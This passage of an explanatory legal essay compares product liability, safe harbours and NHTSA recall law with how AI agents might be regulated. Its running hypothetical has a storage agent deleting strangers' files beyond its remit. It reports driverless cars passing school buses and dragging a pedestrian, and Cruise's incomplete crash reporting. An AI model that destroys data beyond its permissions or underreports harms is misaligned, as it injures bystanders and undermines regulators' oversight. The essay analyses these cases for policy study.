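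Suppose a federal agency let developers of storage agents use either a confirmation step or an output filter. If it allowed both only to keep costs down, a stranger whose folder an agent deleted could still argue that the agent needed the confirmation step. If the agency wanted some developers to use each method to compare them, that claim would probably fail.

If the regulator has made no choice, the claim usually has nothing to conflict with. The claim may be able to proceed even if the regulator decided not to regulate. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman had fallen from a motorboat and died after its propeller struck her. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue because declining to require guards did not amount to deciding that boats should be free to go without them.

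### Products the government approves before sale

Medical devices show how much more protection a manufacturer can get when the government examines the product itself. In 1996 a balloon catheter, a tube with an inflatable tip, burst while a doctor was using it to treat Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label, which also warned against using it in arteries like Riegel's. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

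The U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) that federal law barred these claims. The federal medical device statute overrides any state "requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal requirements for a device. The Court counted tort duties as requirements and found that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval had imposed federal requirements on this particular catheter.

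The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application of this kind and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission to make any change that affects safety. In 2005 the FDA approved only 32 devices this way and cleared 3,148 by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Court had held in 1996 that the easier route did not block tort claims, because the FDA was checking for equivalence, not safety.

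The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012) sets out the policy arguments for and against preemption. Supporters want uniform national rules and trust the FDA's scientists more than juries to weigh a device's risks against its benefits. Opponents reply that approval should be a minimum standard, and that a manufacturer may discover a danger after approval before the FDA does. Lawsuits have also revealed dangers that the agency had missed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer violated FDA requirements, although lower courts disagree about which claims qualify.

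No American agency examines general-purpose models in this way before release, so their developers have nothing like Medtronic's protection. Congress could change that, and current proposals differ on preemption. But Medtronic's protection depended on keeping the catheter almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. A developer that revises its model every few weeks would have to seek approval repeatedly or lose the protection.

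### What the existing AI documents would prove

For now, following the written standards for AI gives a developer only evidence that it took care, and that evidence is stronger the more closely the standard addresses the harm.

California's transparency law, SB 53, aims to prevent catastrophes, so it would hardly matter in the case of the deleted folder. Even if the developer had violated the law by publishing no safety framework, the stranger could not use that violation to prove negligence per se. For the same reason, full compliance with SB 53 would not help the developer show that its agent was safe without a confirmation step.

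A violation could matter much more after a disaster that killed dozens of people. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so victims could argue that a developer that skipped a promised test was negligent per se. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and does not set a standard of care. Victims could reasonably answer that it also requires developers to do what their frameworks say, but no court appears to have ruled on the point.

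The framework is weaker evidence than a regulation because the developer decided which precautions were enough, but it can still help. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* advises manufacturers that following well-known methods of safety evaluation may help them persuade a judge and jury. A developer that can produce its test plan, results and the changes it made in response is in a better position than one that can produce only a policy.

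The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that companies often cite. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not negligence per se, but a jury could treat the framework as evidence of good practice. It mostly describes how to organise the search for risks and leaves the company to decide which precautions to take. A developer could follow the whole framework and still wrongly conclude that its agent didn't need approval to delete data. Evidence that competitors' agents ask before deleting would probably persuade a jury more than either side's reading of the framework.

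Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless expect compliance to carry considerable weight once AI regulation is robust. That seems right, provided the regulation covers the behaviour that caused the harm.

### When a model departs from its developer's own policy

If the storage agent's developer had published a policy promising that its agents always ask before deleting anything permanently, the stranger could use it as evidence. American courts commonly let juries see a company's own safety rules, but the rules do not by themselves set the standard of care. If they did, a company could reduce its liability by having no rules. The policy would show that the developer knew about the danger and thought a confirmation step was practical, which the stranger might otherwise need an expert to prove.

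In negligence, it matters why the model departed from the policy. If the developer's employees skipped a test that the policy required, the stranger has strong evidence of carelessness. If they did everything the policy required and the model still deleted the folder without asking, the policy proves what they wanted the model to do, but not that they were careless.

The policy could help the stranger more under product liability, where the stranger could argue that it describes the agent's intended design, so an agent that departs from it has a manufacturing defect even if the developer was careful. Courts have not established that a behaviour policy can be used this way, and the argument is open to Geistfeld's objection that every failure of a safety measure departs from what its maker intended. The argument is more convincing for a precise promise, such as asking before every permanent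 deletion, than for a general aim such as being helpful and safe. A broken promise could also support a consumer protection claim like those the states have brought against OpenAI.

This gives a cautious developer a reason to publish less. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make such work count as evidence of care. SB 53 partly does the first, but a developer worried about lawsuits can still write a vague framework.

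### California's attempt at a safe harbour

A legislature can also decide in advance to protect companies that comply, by creating a safe harbour that reduces or removes their liability if they meet certain conditions. California considered one for AI in 2025, in SB 813. State Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, presented the bill as a "third-way" model in which independent panels of experts would devise safety standards.

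The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of the bill, under which the attorney general would choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a system injured someone or damaged property while certified, its certification would be a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield".

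Developers cannot currently know whether a jury in some state will consider a confirmation step necessary, and a certificate would settle the matter before release. The defence would also give them a reason to seek certification despite its cost and the risk of exposing weaknesses. The certifier could then demand more care than the law does. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the approach but warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

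In negligence, the defence would affect victims only when the developer was careless and the certifier missed it. In the storage example, if the certifier insisted on the confirmation step, the 40 remaining victims would have no negligence claim to lose. But if the certifier never thought about shared servers and approved the agent without the step, all 200 victims would lose claims worth $1 million, and the developer would save the $400,000 that the step costs.

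According to the committee's analysis, immunity discourages care and makes injured people absorb losses that others caused. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation after a certified system did significant harm, but that would be too late to help the first victims, because the system was certified when it injured them. The attorney general could not amend a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a few organisations were likely to qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

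The certificate would even have protected developers from some claims that device manufacturers still face after *Riegel*. A patient can sue a manufacturer that violated the FDA's requirements, whereas the March version of SB 813 made an exception only for intentional misconduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in 2024 that safe harbours of this kind reduce the incentive to go beyond the required precautions, and could freeze safety practices while AI safety is still poorly understood. A narrower version could have protected developers only from claims about dangers that the certifier had tested for.

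McNerney's bill soon changed. By May, certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This presumption would have made little difference in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim already has to prove carelessness.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, while a companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards. Xinhua mentions no protection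 from lawsuits, and the bill appears to no longer include the defence.

Even without a safe harbour, a good audit is evidence of care. If an auditor had tested the storage agent on a shared server and found that it left other customers' files alone, the developer would have a strong reply to the stranger's claim. An audit of the developer's incident-reporting procedures would help little.

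## How US vehicle defect law works without a standard

An audit or a certificate matters mainly once somebody sues, but a regulator with defect authority can act without a lawsuit, even against a product that meets every written standard. The US government has had this power over cars since Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now exercises it. At first manufacturers only had to warn owners about a defect, but since 1974 they have also had to pay for the repair.

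### Two grounds for a recall

The Act's recall section, now *Notification of defects and noncompliance* in the U.S. Code, gives NHTSA two grounds for ordering a recall. The first is that a vehicle violates one of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set performance requirements for particular features such as brakes and seat belts. The second is that it contains a "defect related to motor vehicle safety", whether or not a standard covers the part that failed.

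Section 30102 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines "defect" and "motor vehicle safety". "Defect" includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". "Motor vehicle safety" means performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents", and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The definition of "defect" is circular, so the courts had to supply most of the term's meaning.

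The Senate's bill listed only defects in design, construction, components and materials, and the Senate committee understood a defect as a mistake in design, manufacture or assembly. The House added "performance" to the list without explaining why. That addition lets NHTSA prove a defect from how a product behaves on the road, without finding the mistake that caused it. Software that learned its behaviour in training would have been very hard to recall under the Senate's version, because often nobody can point to a mistake.

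NHTSA can prove that a vehicle violates a standard only if it has already made clear what the standard requires, so a violation may not be easier to prove than a defect. *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., involved about 91,000 Chrysler Cirrus and Dodge Stratus cars. FMVSS 210 requires seat belt anchorages to withstand 3,000 pounds of force for ten seconds, applied through a metal block that represents a human pelvis. The standard does not specify where on the seat the block should go. Chrysler put it against the seat back, and the anchorages held. A laboratory working for NHTSA put it further forward, and one anchorage gave way at 2,829 pounds.

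NHTSA ordered a recall, Chrysler refused, and the court sided with Chrysler, holding that a manufacturer cannot violate a standard if the agency has not given fair notice of what the standard requires. NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back. The government argued that a recall is not a punishment, but the court replied that a recall, like a fine, costs the manufacturer money.

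The government never claimed that these cars were dangerous. The court limited its answer to cases with "no safety defect at issue" and left open how much warning NHTSA owes a manufacturer before a defect recall. Manufacturers can fairly object that "unreasonable risk" is vaguer than any test procedure. But in a defect case NHTSA has to prove a real danger, and the manufacturer usually has the best records of it.

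### How many failures make a defect

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle or part is defective if it suffers a "significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes any misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. The case concerned a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke, which General Motors (GM) had fitted to about 200,000 of its 1960–65 pickup trucks. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, while the government's lawyers argued that a large number of failures is a defect whatever the cause. The court rejected both positions.

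GM's lawyer had said during the investigation that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Judge Harold Leventhal, who wrote the opinion, concluded that Congress cared about how vehicles perform for the public, not on a manufacturer's proving grounds. But he added that manufacturers do not have to build parts that never fail, and that a wheel that collapsed under four times its specified load would not be defective.

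The rules of proof favour NHTSA. It has to show that the failures happened and that age and wear did not cause them, but it does not have to identify the cause. The manufacturer can then try to prove that owners abused the product in ways nobody could have foreseen. In *Wheels* the government had statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels. Some of those owners had loaded their trucks well above the limit, so the court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

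These rules would suit an AI agent quite well. A regulator could count how often the storage agent treats a neighbour's folder as spare space, even though nobody may be able to explain why it does so. The developer could not avoid responsibility by showing that users give vague instructions or approve deletions without reading them, because users are well known to do both.

### When a risk is unreasonable

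NHTSA also has to show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs that left the driver unable to steer when it broke. GM had sold six times as many replacements for these cars as for the models of adjacent years. On appeal, GM no longer disputed the defect but argued that the part broke only in parking and other slow manoeuvres. Its expert predicted that failures in the roughly 40,000 affected Cadillacs still on the road would injure two people, with less than a 1% chance of killing anyone.

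The court found the risk unreasonable in a single paragraph. Leventhal, who dissented in part, wanted a new trial at which GM could try to show that losing the steering at those speeds was not dangerous. He described the test as a commonsense balancing of safety against cost, and the majority agreed with much of his opinion. The D.C. Circuit took the same commonsense approach in another 1977 case, about a GM carburettor that could cause engine fires.

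In practice, the cost of a recall mattered little if the defect could make a driver lose control. If the Cadillac recall had cost $50 a car, GM would have spent $2 million to prevent a predicted two injuries, and a court using Learned Hand's formula might have thought that too much. The prediction was open to doubt, though. Leventhal complained that GM had relied on the small number of customers who reported accidents, when it could have asked its dealers and customers what had happened.

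Leventhal also distinguished a fault that recurs across a whole class of cars, which can justify a recall, from the occasional "lemon". Every manufacturing process produces a few lemons, and preventing all of them would make cars too expensive. Any dangerous behaviour of the storage agent would recur across its copies, because they are all the same.

### The case the government lost

Counting failures works less well when it is unclear whether the product failed at all. Drivers of GM's X-cars, a family of compact cars, complained that the rear of the car swung round when they braked. NHTSA believed that the rear wheels were locking too early, and by February 1985 it was prepared to classify more than 4,000 complaints as probable cases. GM won after a trial that took 113 court days, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), known as *X-cars*.

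Any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road, so a skid is not evidence of a defect in the way a broken wheel is. The government therefore had to prove that X-cars skidded in conditions where a sound car would not have. Between them, GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. They found no physical cause, and the X-cars' brakes performed at least as well as their competitors'.

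The complaints were also weaker evidence than their number suggests. In January 1983 NHTSA released film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it on television. GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 reports about the 611,651 X-cars whose brake designs remained on the road after GM's 1981 and 1983 recalls, or about one for every 5,000 cars.

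The court did not require an engineering explanation, and accepted that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case. Still, losing the case seems to have made NHTSA more cautious. In 1990 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NHTSA had closed one investigation because it lost a federal appeal, apparently this one, and three more because they were similar.

An AI agent's mistake can be more like a skid than a broken wheel, because the developer could blame the user's instruction or the server's permissions. A regulator would have better evidence than NHTSA had, because an agent can leave a log and testers can give it the same task thousands of times. They could also test competing agents on that task, but this might help the developer. If every agent on the market deleted strangers' files equally often, the developer could cite *X-cars* to argue that its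 product was normal. That argument would not necessarily succeed in a negligence case, where a court can find a whole industry careless.

### From the first complaint to an order

On 16 June 2023 NHTSA received a complaint that an airbag inflator, the metal device that fills the bag with gas, had burst in a Chevrolet Malibu and killed the driver. According to NHTSA's *Final Decision*, the agency knew of four more ruptures in Malibus by July 2024, and in 2025 it received reports of deaths in other cars. In most cases the inflator was a replacement fitted after an earlier crash.

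NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually opens a preliminary evaluation and then, if the evidence warrants it, a more intensive engineering analysis. According to *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the office skipped the preliminary evaluation this time and opened an engineering analysis in October 2025. It sent questions to DTN, the Chinese company whose initials appeared on the inflators, and DTN answered some of them. On 2 April 2026 NHTSA published an initial decision that the inflators contained a safety defect, and gave the public 15 days to comment.

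DTN objected that faulty installation could have caused the accidents and that the inflators might be counterfeit. NHTSA replied that autopsies and police reports linked the injuries to the inflators, and that it did not matter who had made the inflators. On 29 April it issued a final decision that ordered every manufacturer and importer of the inflators to recall them and banned their sale.

By then twelve inflators had burst, killing ten people and severely injuring two. Eight of the ten died after NHTSA received the first complaint, and four of those died after it began its engineering analysis. The agency needed time to connect crashes in different states, and importers had probably brought the parts in illegally, but these deaths show how much harm can happen while a regulator is still establishing a pattern.

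NHTSA normally asks for a voluntary recall before making a formal decision. Fortune (2024) reports that the agency had been investigating inflators from another company, ARC Automotive, since 2015, after two of them blew apart and injured people. In May 2023 NHTSA asked ARC for a recall. ARC refused, and in September the agency issued an initial decision covering 52 million inflators made by ARC and Delphi Automotive, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In December 2024, after reviewing public comments, NHTSA decided it needed to investigate further. The matter was still pending when Sidley wrote about the 2026 order.

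If a manufacturer defies a final order, the dispute goes to a federal court, which hears the evidence afresh, and the government must prove both the defect and the risk. Meanwhile, under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, NHTSA can make the manufacturer notify owners that the agency has found a defect and that the manufacturer is contesting it. Congress added this power in 1974, partly because such cases can take so long. In *Wheels*, for example, the investigation began with a letter from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in September 1968, the agency ordered GM to notify owners in November 1970, and the appeals court sent the case back for trial in 1975.

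### Why most recalls need no order

Orders are rare because the Act puts the first duty on the manufacturer. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA's regulations require the manufacturer to report to the agency within five working days of that decision.

Sidley counts 997 recalls of vehicles and equipment in 2025. Manufacturers began 88% of them without NHTSA's involvement, and the other 12% followed an investigation. NHTSA ordered none of them, so all 997 were formally voluntary. The term is misleading, because the law requires a manufacturer that has found a safety defect to act.

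The penalties give manufacturers a reason to act. In December 2024 the Department of Transportation set the maximum at $27,874 per violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations. Each vehicle can count as a separate violation, so a manufacturer fined the maximum for each vehicle could reach the higher limit at about 5,000 vehicles. By comparison, GM faced a maximum penalty of $400,000 in *Wheels*.

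A manufacturer that recalls early also avoids a formal finding against it. GM recalled 47,371 X-cars in 1981 without admitting that they were defective. NHTSA has reasons to prefer early recalls too, since owners get repairs sooner and the agency does not risk another trial like *X-cars*.

The five days start only when the manufacturer decides that it has a safety defect, so it could be tempted to put off deciding. In *X-cars* the government alleged that, before production began, GM either had determined or should have determined that the brakes were defective. If "should have determined" is enough to start the five days, a manufacturer gains nothing by avoiding the decision. The court did not need to decide whether it is enough, because the government had not proved a defect.

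### Automated technology without a standard

NHTSA traditionally sets standards only for proven technologies. In an enforcement bulletin on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) explained that it can order recalls for defects even when no federal motor vehicle safety standard applies. The agency regards software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment. A company that supplies driving software therefore has its own duty to report safety defects, even if it doesn't build cars.

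The bulletin also extends foreseeable misuse to drivers who stop paying attention. If a system lets drivers hand over control but does not account for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back, NHTSA may treat the design as an unreasonable risk. Benavides's estate and Angulo made a similar argument to the jury in their case against Tesla.

In NHTSA's view, if engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if the software has never failed. The agency could then require a recall before the first crash. This is most useful for conventional code, where a programmer can find the faulty line. The cause of a neural network's behaviour is often unknown, so in those cases NHTSA would have to go back to counting failures.

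In parts of the bulletin, NHTSA overstates the case law. It quotes *Pitman Arms* for the proposition that a systematic defect in a class of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk. The quotation comes from Leventhal's partial dissent, and NHTSA left out his requirement that the defect cause failures in a vital component. Without that requirement, the rule might also cover defects in minor parts such as the radio.

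In its April draft, NHTSA (2016) acknowledged that the failures must be attributable to the vehicle and not to the driver or the road, as *X-cars* requires. The final version, published in September, omits that sentence and the draft's guidance on cybersecurity, though NHTSA maintained that it had authority over cybersecurity too. None of this changed the law, because the bulletin is only guidance. A manufacturer that disagrees with it can still make NHTSA prove its case in court.

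### What a recall cannot do

A recall does not compensate the families of the drivers killed by the replacement inflators. They would have to sue in tort, and they would first have to find a company to sue. The recall may not remove the remaining inflators either. NHTSA's *What to Know*, a page of advice for car owners, warns that "a traditional recall is unlikely" because no list of the affected cars exists. A regulator would face the same problem with an AI model that anyone can download.

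The need to show a pattern is a more serious limit for AI, because a harmful act may happen only once before the developer replaces the model. Tests could show the pattern instead. Leventhal thought tests could reveal a systematic defect if they showed that failure was likely in circumstances drivers normally encounter. AISI's cybersecurity exercise might not meet that condition, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

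The storage agent would raise no such difficulty, because it wrongly deletes files 200 times a year in ordinary use, and a court could well consider that a significant number of failures. But NHTSA has no authority over storage software, and the Safety Act's definition of safety covers accidents, death and injury, not lost files. A regulator would need a statute that covered AI systems and treated destroying someone's data as a safety risk before it could order a recall of the agent.

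## How driving software has been recalled for its behaviour

NHTSA's authority covers software that drives a car. Since 2022, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have recalled such software because of how their cars behaved in traffic, although no federal standard covered the behaviour. In several of these cases, the cars repeated the behaviour after the repair.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla began giving some customers a test version of "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets while the driver supervises. Tesla had deliberately programmed the car to roll through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do this, but it is illegal.

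After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. Tesla switched the feature off with an update sent over the internet.

A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because FSD could, among other things, drive into a junction without stopping completely at the stop sign. Removing the deliberate rolling stop had evidently not ensured that the cars would always stop completely. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into reports that FSD ran red lights and broke other traffic laws.

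### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Tesla's largest recall of this kind concerned drivers' behaviour as much as the software. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles, and examined 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Benavides's estate and Angulo later made a similar argument at trial. Tesla's update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

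NHTSA doubted that the remedy was enough. In April 2024 it opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem, and in May it told Tesla that it had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. Two million cars will have some crashes whatever their software does, so the 20 crashes alone are weak evidence that the remedy failed. NHTSA's stronger concern was that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who need a safeguard against inattention are probably the most likely to turn it off.

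### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move out of traffic, a sensible response to most minor collisions.

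In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for an update meant to keep a car stationary after a collision like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The update got little real-world testing, because California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company had stopped its driverless service everywhere, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

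### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025, one of its taxis approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

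NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that one incident, which it had learned about from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses. In one, the car set off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district complained that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended". Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had asked it to, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend its service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees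 to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and drove the car on.

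Waymo's fix prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo updated all of them between 5 and 17 November, before filing the report on 10 December. It owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The filing also shows how much freedom a manufacturer has over when it must notify the regulator. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and a safety committee ordered an urgent update on 30 October. But the company did not formally decide to conduct a recall until 2 December, which started the five-day period for telling NHTSA. The delay did not hold up this repair, but a similar delay could matter more if the first repair were inadequate and the regulator learned of the problem late.

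Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. By late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes one case in which a car stopped behind a bus in Austin, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

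On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said its software fix was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

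The incidents after November 2025 show that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but it may still have made it less common. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA then had almost a year to find more incidents. Even if the update had cut the monthly rate by two-thirds, nine school months at the lower rate would have produced more incidents than two months at the original rate. As Bot Mutiny notes, NHTSA marked its total count as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

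### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. Its filing for an earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars drove into construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. The other seven happened on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

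The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all of those still driving without a human had new software by 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority, and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem and began letting them return on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another episode, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country too.

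Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers, citing the recall documents, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the figure from the earlier freeway recall.

The first recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and has no software remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the software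 update for the second recall on 6 November, and it is too early to judge whether it works.

Waymo had already kept its cars away from a danger as a temporary remedy in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that detected flood water on a 40 mph road on 20 April, slowed down, and still drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after this one incident. While it developed a permanent fix, it kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This kind of remedy loses the company business, but its effect is easy to predict, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

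### Describing the fault from the outside

NHTSA could investigate Waymo's software without understanding it. In its questions to the company, NHTSA defined the behaviour at issue in terms that any bystander could apply, such as driving past a school bus whose stop arm is out. Waymo then had to find the cause. In *Wheels*, the government could likewise prove a defect from failures on the road without explaining them.

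The recall form has a space for the federal safety standard that a vehicle violates. Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floods and freeway construction. Traffic law does cover school buses, however. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that all 50 states have laws on stopping for them, and the NTSB cites the section of the Texas Transportation Code that the cars in Austin appeared to break.

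Traffic laws are written standards for driving rather than for building software, and they leave gaps. The filing on the flooded road cites no traffic law, only the risk that entering deep water can make a car lose control. An ordinary understanding of good driving was enough to identify the problem. A regulator of storage agents would have no equivalent of a traffic code, so it would have to rely on this looser kind of judgement much more often.

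Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies, under a standing order, to report certain crashes in which an automated system was operating at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

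The order depends on companies reporting crashes fully. In its first reports on the San Francisco crash, Cruise did not disclose that its car had dragged the woman, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The order also covers only crashes, which excludes the school bus incidents and the cars among the freeway cones. Austin's evidence came from cameras on its buses. Waymo found other incidents by monitoring its own fleet, which is useful as long as the company reports what it finds. No camera would record an agent deleting the stranger's folder, so the developer's logs might be the only record.

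### Why the same behaviour can return

Unlike a replaced wheel, repaired driving software can fail again because of a change to an unrelated part of the system. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was harmless until the company changed a different part of the system, so a later update to the software's predictions could make the rule cause problems again.

A remedy may also fix only one of several causes of a behaviour. Waymo's update addressed cars that moved off because the software classified them as obstructing the bus. It would not necessarily help a car that failed to recognise the bus, or one that drove on after advice from a human operator. The recall filing defines the defect by the first cause, but a child crossing the road is at risk if the car moves for any reason. NHTSA's broader definition lets it ask about all of these causes.

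Learned behaviour is also harder to correct than conventional code. Tesla could switch off the rolling stop, but a neural network contains no single instruction that an engineer can delete. Its developer usually adds examples of the right behaviour and retrains it, which makes a mistake less likely in situations that resemble the examples. The network may still make the mistake when a bus is at an odd angle or half hidden behind a lorry. Retraining can also change other behaviour unintentionally.

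A company cannot easily show by testing that an update has fixed the problem. Suppose a car wrongly passes one school bus in every 10,000 it meets. To be 95% confident that an update had brought the rate below that level, the company would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. It can simulate most of them, but the result then depends on how well the simulation represents real streets. If the company releases new software a month later, the result may no longer apply.

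NHTSA's power to reopen a recall is especially important for software. If the agency had treated the school bus recall as finished when Waymo updated the last car, it would have closed the matter before the company filed its report.

### A good average and a bad habit

Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers reports. These are the company's own comparisons, and their results depend on which human drivers and roads they include. But if they are even roughly right, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would injure more people.

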